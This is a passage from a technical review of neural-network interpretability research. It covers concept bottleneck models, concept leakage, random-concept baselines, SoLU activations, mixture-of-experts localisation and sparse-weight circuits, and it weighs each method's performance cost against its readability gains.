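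The same experiments also compared the bottleneck with post-hoc interpretation. Linear probes on the ordinary bird network got 9.3 per cent of the concepts wrong, almost three times the bottleneck's error. On X-rays, the probes' average concept error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck. So, at least in networks of this kind, someone who knows in advance which concepts matter can read them more accurately from a network trained to represent them than from an ordinary one.

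A bottleneck may also reduce reliance on accidental patterns. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the joint bottleneck 48.2 per cent. The bottleneck did better because many species share each concept, so the concepts were less closely tied to one background. Koh and colleagues did not expect every list of concepts to give this protection.

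### Correcting concepts at test time

A user can change a concept value and let f recompute the answer. Suppose a model calculates severity as 0.2 + 0.8 × spurs + 1.1 × narrowing. If it predicts 0.9 for spurs and 0.2 for narrowing, the severity is 1.14. A radiologist who sees clear narrowing can replace the 0.2 with 1, which raises the severity to 2.02.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their stored labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. This reduction is much larger than any difference between the models in the table, but it requires a person to examine each X-ray. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected. The bird result is optimistic because it assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look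 alike.

The training method affected how well corrections worked. With all ten X-ray concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its second function, f, had learned from true concept values. Without corrections, it was slightly less accurate than the others. When joint training gave the concepts too little weight, replacing predicted concept values with true ones slightly increased the error, because f had learned to use values that differed from the true ones.

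### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) proposed a looser constraint in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*. It gives each chosen concept its own axis in a layer but lets the prediction also use information outside the named concepts.

The method has two parts. Whitening shifts and rescales the activations z so that every axis has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two axes are correlated. A rotation then turns the axes towards the concepts:

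z′ = QᵀW(z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹,

where μ is the average activation, Σ is the table of variances and correlations (the covariance matrix), and Q is the rotation. Whitened activations stay whitened after any rotation, so training can choose Q freely. It picks the rotation that gives example pictures of concept j the highest average activation along axis j.

Training mostly improves the classifier with Q fixed, but every 20 batches it adjusts Q using the concept pictures. These pictures can come from a different dataset, so the main training images need no concept labels.

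Chen and colleagues replaced one normalisation layer in trained networks with a whitening layer, then trained the networks for one more pass over the data. The networks had to recognise 365 types of place, and each run used three concepts chosen at random from 80.

| Network | Original accuracy | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
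| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

These differences are small, but the constraint leaves most of the layer free. A late layer of ResNet-18 has 512 channels, so naming three leaves 509 for everything else, and those act much like a residual channel. Bau and colleagues had already shown that rotating a layer need not reduce accuracy, so this result is less surprising than the same accuracy from a bottleneck would be.

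The layer separated concepts better. Chen and colleagues divided the similarity between pictures of different concepts by the similarity between pictures of the same concept. This ratio fell from 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0.35 in one with the whitening layer. Adding a loss that rewarded an ordinary network for recognising the concepts lowered it only to 0.85.

An axis doesn't always represent the concept it is named after. In the second layer of the network, the pictures that most activated the "airplane" axis mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background. Early layers can detect colours but not whole aircraft. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that forcing all axes to be uncorrelated may be too strict for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky", which often occur together.

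### Adding a bottleneck to a frozen network

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) showed how to add a concept bottleneck without retraining the main network or labelling its training data with concepts. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a trained network, remove its final classifier and freeze the rest, called the backbone. For an input x it produces activations f(x).
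2. Find a direction cᵢ for each concept. The researchers used the TCAV method, with 50 pairs of pictures with and without the concept.
3. Project the activations onto each direction. The concept score is f(x)·cᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖², so activations of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 2.
4. Train a new linear classifier on the scores, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero so that people can read the rest.
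5. If accuracy is too low, freeze everything so far and train a residual predictor that takes the original activations and adds its output to the classifier's.

The new classifier can run beside the original, so adding it doesn't have to reduce the accuracy users get. But the new classifier's weights then explain its own decisions, which may differ from the original's.

The researchers tested the method on six datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, COCO-Stuff contains everyday scenes, CUB is the bird collection, and HAM10000 and ISIC contain pictures of skin lesions. The scores, which all have a maximum of 1, are accuracy for the two CIFAR datasets and CUB, and measures of ranking quality for the other three.

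| Dataset | Original | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' claim that the method works "without sacrificing model performance" is roughly true with the residual predictor, although the score falls by about 0.02 on three of the six datasets. With concepts alone, the drop ranges from 0.016 on HAM10000 to 0.181 on CIFAR-100. The concept-only model scored 0.085 lower than the original on ISIC, although they describe it as matching the original on both skin datasets.

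On CIFAR-100, the residual predictor recovers 16 of the 18 percentage points lost. The researchers report that it changes the answer only when the concept classifier is wrong, which would mean it corrects that classifier rather than replacing it. They also warn that the residual predictor may dominate when the list of concepts is inadequate.

Concept names can replace labelled pictures if the backbone is CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns the word "stripes" into a direction in the same space as its image activations. With 527 names from a public database of common-sense facts, the concept-only score on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.520 to 0.600. CLIP was less reliable for specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for.

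The labour cost was also lower. On the bird dataset, an ordinary concept bottleneck needed 20 times as many annotations to reach similar performance.

### The 2024 replication

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the study to test its three main claims. They generally confirmed that the method preserves performance and doesn't require labelled concepts, but they could not confirm that users can improve a model by editing its concept weights.

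The original study reported substantial gains when users deleted weights for misleading concepts, such as a background that happened to appear with one class during training. In one of the replication's tests, deleting such weights raised accuracy from 0.8637 to 0.8639. In its user study, users did no better than chance, as accuracy fell from 0.822 to 0.733 when they chose which weights to delete and to 0.741 when the weights were chosen at random.

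The team also tried the method on sound recordings. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, accuracy was 0.613 for the original model and 0.603 for the best version with a bottleneck. On ESC-50, which covers 50 kinds of sound, accuracy fell from 0.670 to 0.410, even with the residual predictor. The method therefore preserved performance much better on the image tasks than on sound.

### Two comparisons from 2026

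Early post-hoc bottlenecks used concept lists chosen without examining the backbone. PCBM-ReD, which Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) describe in *Concepts from Representations*, takes its concepts from the backbone. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image activations, then has a multimodal language model describe the pictures that most activate each feature and discard descriptions that aren't visual or relevant to the task. A selection algorithm then adds concepts one at a time, choosing the one that most improves the reconstruction of the activations.

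The method then rewrites each image's activations as a sum of a few concept directions, discards the remainder and trains a linear classifier on the result, with no residual predictor.

PCBM-ReD, which classifies images through a layer of named concepts, averaged 86.97 per cent accuracy across 11 image tasks, compared with 87.38 per cent for a linear classifier on the same CLIP activations. Two earlier bottleneck methods averaged 85.72 and 83.39 per cent. PCBM-ReD beat the linear classifier by 0.6 points on ImageNet, a large collection of images of everyday objects, but lost by 1.1 points on aircraft models, 1.7 on satellite images and 1.8 on skin tumours. These three specialised tasks account for most of the average loss.

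A farm-monitoring study shows a larger loss of performance. Veterinarians judge pain in sheep with a scale that describes ear position, tightening around the eyes and nose shape. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) first built a network that could attend to these descriptions while judging a photograph. Its attention maps looked sensible, but removing a whole description changed the output score by only about 0.0001, because the network was using the animal's appearance through a path that bypassed the descriptions.

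They closed that path with a concept bottleneck, so that the final classifier received only scores for the scale's descriptions. This lowered Cohen's kappa by 0.05 to 0.10. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If chance agreement were 40 per cent, a fall of 0.05 to 0.10 would correspond to 3 to 6 percentage points of agreement.

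Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán then removed the concept labels from training but kept the bottleneck. Kappa didn't change, while concept accuracy fell from 0.801 to 0.109. The classifier still had to use the concept units, but the units no longer represented the concepts. This result also suggests that closing the other path caused the loss in kappa, and that training the units to represent the concepts required labelling work but didn't reduce performance further.

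The concept accuracy of 0.801 is lower than the 0.869 that would come from always choosing the most common state of each facial feature. The trained bottleneck was still more useful than that strategy, because it found the rarer signs of pain at 3.5 to 8.3 times the rate at which they occur. Letting information pass between regions of the face raised kappa by 0.078 but lowered concept accuracy by 0.110, because the score for an ear then partly reflected the eyes and nose.

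### Which baselines are matched

The table compares each model only with the baseline in its own study, because absolute accuracies from different studies aren't comparable. On the bird dataset, PCBM-ReD reached 84.8 per cent with a bottleneck, while unconstrained networks reached 82.5 per cent in Koh and colleagues' study and 61.2 per cent in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study. The difference is mostly due to better backbones.

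| Study | Baseline | Remaining mismatch | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Same architecture and images | The plain baseline lacks concept labels; the multitask one has them | None on X-rays; 2.4 to 6.8 points on birds |
| Chen and colleagues | The same network before whitening | The whitened network has one more pass of training | From a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 0.6 |
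| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | Same frozen backbone, usually with a new linear classifier | On CUB and HAM10000, the baseline keeps its original classifier | 0.016 to 0.181 without the residual; 0.001 to 0.021 with it |
| Gong and colleagues | Linear classifier on the same frozen backbone | The bottleneck uses a language model to choose concepts | 0.4 points on average |
| Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán | Other designs under the same five-fold cross-validation | The designs differ in more than the bottleneck | 0.05 to 0.10 in kappa |

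The best-matched comparisons use frozen backbones, because both classifiers then receive identical activations. But they can't test what would happen if the whole network had to learn the concepts from the start. Koh and colleagues come closer, although they also began with pretrained networks.

### Leakage

A concept's score can leak information that has little to do with the concept's name. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to predict "male" and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

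A numerical version shows how the concept can stay perfectly accurate. Suppose a model gives these scores to four equally common groups:

| Person | Score for "young" | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Young man | 0.9 | Yes |
| Young woman | 0.7 | Yes |
| Older man | 0.3 | No |
| Older woman | 0.1 | No |

After rounding, every age is correct. But a small non-linear classifier can also identify each person's sex from the unrounded score, although age and sex are unrelated in this group. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and defines it by the condition

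I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

which means that the predicted concept Ĉ carries more information about the answer Y than the true concept C does. Here the true concept carries none and the score carries one bit. Inter-concept leakage is similar, except that the score for one concept contains extra information about another.

Leakage makes corrections unreliable. If a user raises a young woman's score for "young" from 0.7 to 1 because she is certainly young, the classifier may now predict that she is a man, since 1 is closest to 0.9, the score for young men. The explanation is also wrong, because it attributes the prediction of sex to age.

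Leakage may have helped some models in the earlier comparisons. On birds, joint training cut the error in the answers from 24.3 to 19.9 per cent but the error in the concepts only from 3.4 to 3.1 per cent, so some of the improvement in the answers may have come from extra information in the unrounded scores. In 2021, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues concluded in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that the models had difficulty meeting their goals, including interpretability and reliable intervention.

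Researchers have to test for leakage separately, because high accuracy can't reveal it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by giving each training image another image's concept labels and retraining the model. The labels then contain no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still predicts well must be passing information in some other way. A label-free bottleneck, which gets its concept labels from CLIP instead of people, leaked strongly. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

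Other tests estimate the extra information directly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score. An energy-based model scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the answer.

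These estimates come from a single training run and depend on how they were measured. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to detect the extra information. They tested the measure mainly on artificial data.

### Random concepts

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions in post-hoc bottlenecks with random ones, which have no meaning. As the number of random directions grew, accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Bottlenecks built from real concept lists did only marginally better than random ones of the same size.

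Enough random measurements of a layer's activations can preserve all the information in them. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, that always equal t and 2t. The arbitrary combination 3a₁ − a₂ equals 3t − 2t = t, so this one meaningless score is enough to recover both activations. A classifier that receives only the score can then make the same predictions as the original.

In general, if the activations fill only m dimensions of a larger space, m random directions almost always suffice. Schmalwasser and colleagues write the activations as a = Uz, where z lists the m hidden coordinates. The random scores are c = σ(Pa), where P is a random matrix and σ is a reversible function. If the original classifier multiplies a by a matrix W_g, the new one can reproduce its result by computing

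W_g U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c),

where (PU)⁺ reverses the random mixing. Real activations don't lie exactly in such a flat space, but related results for curved surfaces show that the number of directions needed depends mainly on m, and only weakly on the size of the layer.

This changes the interpretation of several earlier results. The CLIP version of the post-hoc bottleneck improved on CIFAR-100 partly because it used 527 concepts instead of 170, and a longer list of random directions would also have improved accuracy. PCBM-ReD selects concepts that together reconstruct the activations well, so we would expect nearly equal accuracy whether or not the names are right. The test is stricter for PCBM-ReD than for the random bottlenecks, though, because it describes each image with only a few concepts.

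Schmalwasser and colleagues then checked the concepts themselves on artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. Each picture's shape, colour and texture determine which of 36 classes it belongs to. The team compared the bottleneck's trained classifier with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. If the concept scores are right, both should classify the pictures accurately.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Correct rule |
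|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, pictures from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| True labels, unrelated abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3, an image model | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier was almost perfect in every case, while the correct rule's accuracy ranged from perfect to barely better than guessing. Concept accuracy was also misleading. It was 85 per cent with Grounding DINO's labels, even though the detector often missed concepts that were present. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so missing the few that are present lowers average accuracy only slightly.

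Random labelling errors did little harm because they cancelled out during training, but systematic errors don't cancel. If a labelling model marks "boat" whenever an image contains water, the concept direction will point partly towards water. The artificial shapes were unusually hard for detectors trained on natural photographs, so the errors may be smaller in ordinary use. However, *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* replicated a method that names sparse autoencoder features and found a similar problem on natural images, where many active units didn't match their assigned concepts.

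### Remedies and their price

The strictest remedy for leakage is a hard bottleneck, which passes on only yes or no for each concept. In the example of the four groups, rounding the scores would reduce accuracy in predicting sex from 100 to 50 per cent. Rounding removes the accuracy that came from leakage, and the remaining errors show what the list of concepts lacks.

The independent bottleneck gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost on real data when leakage is prevented. On the bird task, its second function is trained on true yes-or-no labels, so it can't learn to use the decimals in the first function's scores. Its error rate on birds was 24.0 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for joint training. Leakage may not account for all of the 4.1-point difference, because joint training also lets the two functions adjust to each other.

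A milder change converts each concept score to a probability between 0 and 1 before passing it to the final classifier. Koh and colleagues found that this raised the joint model's error on birds from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent but made corrections work better. Probabilities can still leak information, as the four scores for "young" show.

Better concept labels address the problem of meaningless units. They require people to annotate the data, as in the sheep study, or a check on labels supplied by another model. For concepts learned from a separate collection of pictures, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to tell that collection from the task's own pictures and calculate 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. A result near 0 means the collections look alike, and a result near 2 means the concepts may not transfer.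 In their experiments, this number had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual concept errors.

Their check for systematic labelling errors, which measures how strongly the errors correlate with the backbone's activations, was less convincing. It ranked Grounding DINO slightly ahead of CLIP and DINOv3, but the correct rule reached only 4 per cent accuracy with Grounding DINO's labels, far less than with the other two.

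A residual channel also recovers most of the accuracy, but it may undermine corrections, as the theory section describes. Training the channel last, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did, at least leaves the concept classifier's weights unchanged.

Concept embeddings recover accuracy less visibly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that they tend to amplify leakage, in which concept representations carry information that the concept names don't describe, and that they may be harder to interpret than single scores. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) presents MixCEM, a model that tries to limit the harm by learning to use leaked information only when an input resembles the training data. The paper reports higher accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without corrections. The explanation is less complete, however, because predictions on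 familiar inputs still depend partly on the leaked information.

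## Graded experiments: pressing units and circuits towards single concepts

A paired comparison shows how much a constraint reduces performance at one strength. In a graded experiment, researchers train networks on the same task under different amounts of pressure to localise concepts, then plot performance against the localisation they obtain. Performance may fall little at first and then steeply as localisation increases. The result also depends on how the researchers measure localisation, because training can improve the score on a poor measure without making the network easier to understand.

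### Units that favour one class

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, varied how strongly the units of image classifiers favour single classes. For each unit, they averaged the activation over all the pictures of each class and calculated a selectivity index,

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the average for the class that activates the unit most and μ_rest is the average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.6 for cats and 0.2 for everything else scores 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

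They then added the index to the training loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean SI).

A positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. The researchers trained 20 networks at each setting of α and did not apply it to the output layer, which has to be class-selective.

The main test used ResNet18, a standard image network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Without the extra term, the mean index was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6 per cent. With α at −1, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6 per cent. With α at −3, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was statistically the same as without the extra term. Accuracy declined only when the index fell below about 0.10. On the easier CIFAR-10 dataset, a similar network lost no accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20.

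Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, reduced ResNet18's accuracy significantly even at the smallest reward, and accuracy fell to about 25 per cent with α at 5. Ordinary training had therefore produced about as much class selectivity as the network could have without losing accuracy.

A network could in principle avoid the penalty by representing classes along directions that don't align with single neurons, as in the rotation experiment of Bau and colleagues. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the mixtures of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity, not just moved it from single units to mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed.

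These results concern selectivity for classes, which are not the same as concepts. Suppose a unit detects fur perfectly, and 100 of the 200 classes are furry animals. Its activation is 1 for those classes and 0 for the rest, so its index is only 0.34. A unit that responds equally to goldfish and buses, and to nothing else, scores 0.99. A polysemantic unit can therefore score far higher than a monosemantic one, and a reward for selectivity would push the fur detector towards a single species. The experiment shows that forcing units to specialise in classes substantially reduces performance. It doesn't measure how much performance would be lost by giving units single concepts, many of which are useful because several classes share them.

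A mild constraint can also leave performance almost unchanged because it has very little effect. Diederich (2025), in *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on one book while penalising attention between different blocks of related words. With the full penalty in every layer, the score for keeping to the blocks rose from 0.12 to 0.51, and perplexity was 22 per cent higher than without a penalty. Of the penalised settings, concentrating the penalty in the last layers gave the smallest increase in perplexity, 4 per cent, but also the lowest score, 0.19.

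### An activation function that favours single neurons

At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce superposition in language models by changing one function. Instead of acting on each neuron separately, the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The fraction is largest for the most active neuron, and the fractions for all the neurons add up to 1. With four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 95 per cent of its length. The input (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps only a quarter of it. Training with SoLU therefore favours networks that put each concept on its own neuron.

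In preliminary experiments, using the SoLU activation function made neurons much easier to interpret, but a SoLU model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30 to 50 per cent smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues thought this result was to be expected if ordinary models gain performance from superposition.

They then followed SoLU with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. This almost eliminated the drop in performance. In models from about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, SoLU with normalisation performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. In most cases the losses differed by no more than 0.01 nats, and training was less than 1 per cent slower. The baselines had the same architecture and training settings apart from the new function, so the comparison is well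 matched, and it covers an unusually wide range of sizes.

To measure interpretability, the team drew 60 neurons at random from each of ten models, a SoLU model and an ordinary one at each of five sizes. Raters spent one or two minutes on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. Switching to SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to 60 per cent in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in the largest, 64-layer models. Normalisation without SoLU gave about half the improvement in the one model where the team tried it.

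This looks like a large gain in interpretability at no cost in performance, but the normalisation step partly undoes the constraint. Dividing by the standard deviation removes any overall change of scale, so it can restore a pattern that SoLU has shrunk:

| Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6) |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

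After SoLU, the concentrated pattern is about three times as long as the spread-out one, but normalisation makes their lengths equal. The sum in SoLU's denominator is the same for every neuron, so normalisation cancels it, and the combined function is equivalent to normalising xᵢ exp(xᵢ). That function still favours large single activations, which may explain why some concepts moved to their own neurons. Others could stay spread over many neurons at low strength and regain their influence through normalisation.

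The raters looked at activations before normalisation, where the spread-out concepts were weakest and easiest to miss. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that SoLU might make some concepts easier to read while making others harder to find. They later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron that responds to one concept when strongly active can respond to several others when weakly active.

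The 30 to 50 per cent penalty is therefore a better estimate than the near-zero figure of the performance lost by suppressing superposition in these models. The extra normalisation resembles the residual channel in a concept bottleneck in that it recovers performance by carrying information that the readable units omit. However, a residual channel is a separate path whose contribution researchers can measure, whereas SoLU mixes the hidden concepts into the same neurons.

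### Experts that write to separate places

Developers adopted mixture-of-experts models for their efficiency. If running only a few experts for each token also makes neurons more specialised, these models may gain some localisation without losing performance.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested this on 12 existing language models, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. They trained probes that could use only a limited number of neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe with a single neuron was often nearly as accurate as one with many, while in ordinary models it was much worse. The difference was larger for models that used a smaller share of their experts. Single neurons matched concepts less well in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent.

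Two features of the test favour the mixtures. Herbst and colleagues took the best result from all the experts in all the layers, and a model with many experts has more neurons to choose from. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router (the component that chooses the experts) sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. The models differed in training as well as in routing. The study supports the idea that sparse routing helps to localise concepts, but it doesn't measure how much a deliberate constraint would reduce performance.

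Other designs add a constraint. Monet builds a structure like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary into the experts and trains it with the rest of the model. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) restricts where the experts can write. In a standard mixture, each selected expert produces a full list of activations and the layer adds these lists together, so the outputs of two specialised experts can still interfere with each other. In a Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE), every expert reads the full input but writes only to its own part of the output.

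The team first tried this on a small artificial task with 32 hidden causes, where the network saw one noisy pattern produced by a cause and had to predict another. Ordinary networks, standard mixtures and MoWE networks all predicted 97.8 per cent of the bits correctly. Both mixtures learned to choose experts according to the cause, but only MoWE, by separating the outputs, also concentrated the information about each cause in a few output positions.

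The language models had 19 layers and trained on 10 billion tokens of science and source code. Each MoWE layer had 768 experts, one for each output position, and used 38 of them per token. To measure readability, a language model described each position and rated the description on new passages, much as in the automated scoring of sparse autoencoder features. The team corrected this rating, r, for vague descriptions that would fit almost anything:

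specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q),

where q is the rating when the description comes from a different position. If r is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the specificity is 0.5.

| | Ordinary network | Standard mixture | MoWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored | 104 million | 364 million | 274 million |
| Multiply-and-add operations per token | 133.2 million | 137.8 million | 133.4 million |
| Loss on test text (nats) | 2.452 | 2.220 | 2.417 |
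| Specificity of output positions | 0.375 | 0.268 | 0.523 |
| Specificity after a random rotation | 0.375 | 0.289 | 0.384 |

Whether MoWE performs better or worse depends on the baseline. Its perplexity is about 3 per cent lower than that of an ordinary network using the same computation, but about 22 per cent higher than that of a standard mixture. The second comparison comes closer to isolating the constraint, because both models use routing and differ mainly in where the experts can write. However, the standard mixture also has a third more parameters and uses 3 per cent more computation. Even so, a developer able to store all those experts could also build the standard mixture, so the constraint probably does worsen performance substantially.

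The rotation test supports the claim that MoWE's positions themselves are readable. Rotation made them much less specific but had little effect on the other two models, whose output positions were no more readable than random directions. Features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary network scored 0.489, about as specific as MoWE's positions. The constraint therefore made MoWE about as readable as a sparse autoencoder could have made the ordinary network without changing it.

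Readable positions gave an incomplete explanation of the network's predictions. Mankash and colleagues traced the prediction "degrees" after "A right angle is 90" through four positions with suitable descriptions, such as "measurement numbers". Setting all four to zero lowered the probability of "degrees" only from 0.715 to 0.670, so most of the support came from elsewhere. The readability results come from only one trained network of each kind. In an earlier test with 10 layers and half as much training, the ordinary network's loss was 0.07 nats lower than MoWE's, so MoWE's advantage depends on size and training time.

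### Training with most weights at zero

The designs above put pressure on activations or outputs, whereas an OpenAI team led by Leo Gao put it on the connections. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes training a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. If a neuron takes input from only a few places, training has less opportunity to spread a concept over many places, and a person has fewer connections to follow.

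At each training step, the optimiser first updates all the weights. The method then keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two weights out of four, (0.9, −0.02, 0.1, −0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). The next update still covers the zeroed weights, so a lost connection can return if its update is large enough.

Training begins with all the weights and gradually removes most of them, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains. A milder constraint allows about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero at any point. The models are small by current standards, typically with 8 layers and a context of 256 tokens.

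To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, the model has to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. In another, it has to choose between ".add" and "+=", depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. The pruning procedure attaches a switch to each node and trains the switches to keep the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the main list of activations. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation over the training data. A circuit's size is the number of non-zero weights, or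 edges, between the remaining nodes.

Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with similar loss on the training data. Performance dropped sharply when the team removed a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, so the circuits were also necessary for the tasks.

The graded experiments varied the total number of weights and the number allowed to be non-zero. With the total fixed, allowing fewer non-zero weights made circuits smaller but raised the loss. With the number of non-zero weights fixed, widening the network made circuits smaller and lowered the loss, because training had more possible connections to choose from and each neuron needed fewer of them. Builders can therefore relax the trade-off between circuit size and loss by using a larger network.

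But larger networks need more computation, and this is their main disadvantage. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits designed for this can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Weights scattered irregularly through a matrix don't fit the fast circuits, so the chip either multiplies all the zeros as well or uses the slower circuits. Training is also inefficient, because the program computes updates even for weights that are currently zero, and many neurons end up inactive.

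These problems explain why sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones. Better software might close some of the gap. But Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware would need extra space to route each weight separately, so this kind of network could never be as efficient as a dense one. They don't expect it to reach the capability of the best models.

With the illustrative scaling exponent used earlier, 0.06, a model handicapped by a factor of 100 would have a loss 1.32 times as high, so a loss of 2.0 nats would become 2.6. A factor of 1,000 would raise it to 3.0. The true exponent for these models could be quite different, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much performance a developer would lose by switching to sparse weights without a larger budget.

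The other limit is size. Gao and colleagues could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

### A circuit for closing a string

The simplest circuit the team examined has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model reads code containing an opening bracket and quotation mark, (" or (', followed by some text, and has to close the string with the same kind of mark. The circuit works in four steps:

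1. The two kinds of opening mark enter the network with different activations.
2. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes active for either kind of mark. This is the quote detector. A second neuron leads to a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. This is the quote classifier.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value from there to the end of the text.
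4. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

The third step relies on attention, in which each earlier position supplies a "key", the current position supplies a "query", and their product determines how much attention the earlier position receives. In this circuit, the query is nearly the same for every text, so differences in attention come from the keys. Suppose the product is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at each of 20 other positions. The opening mark then receives exp(5)/(exp(5) + 20), or 88 per cent of the attention. If the classifier's value there is +1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, and 0 at every other position, the head delivers +0.88 or −0.88 to the end of the text.

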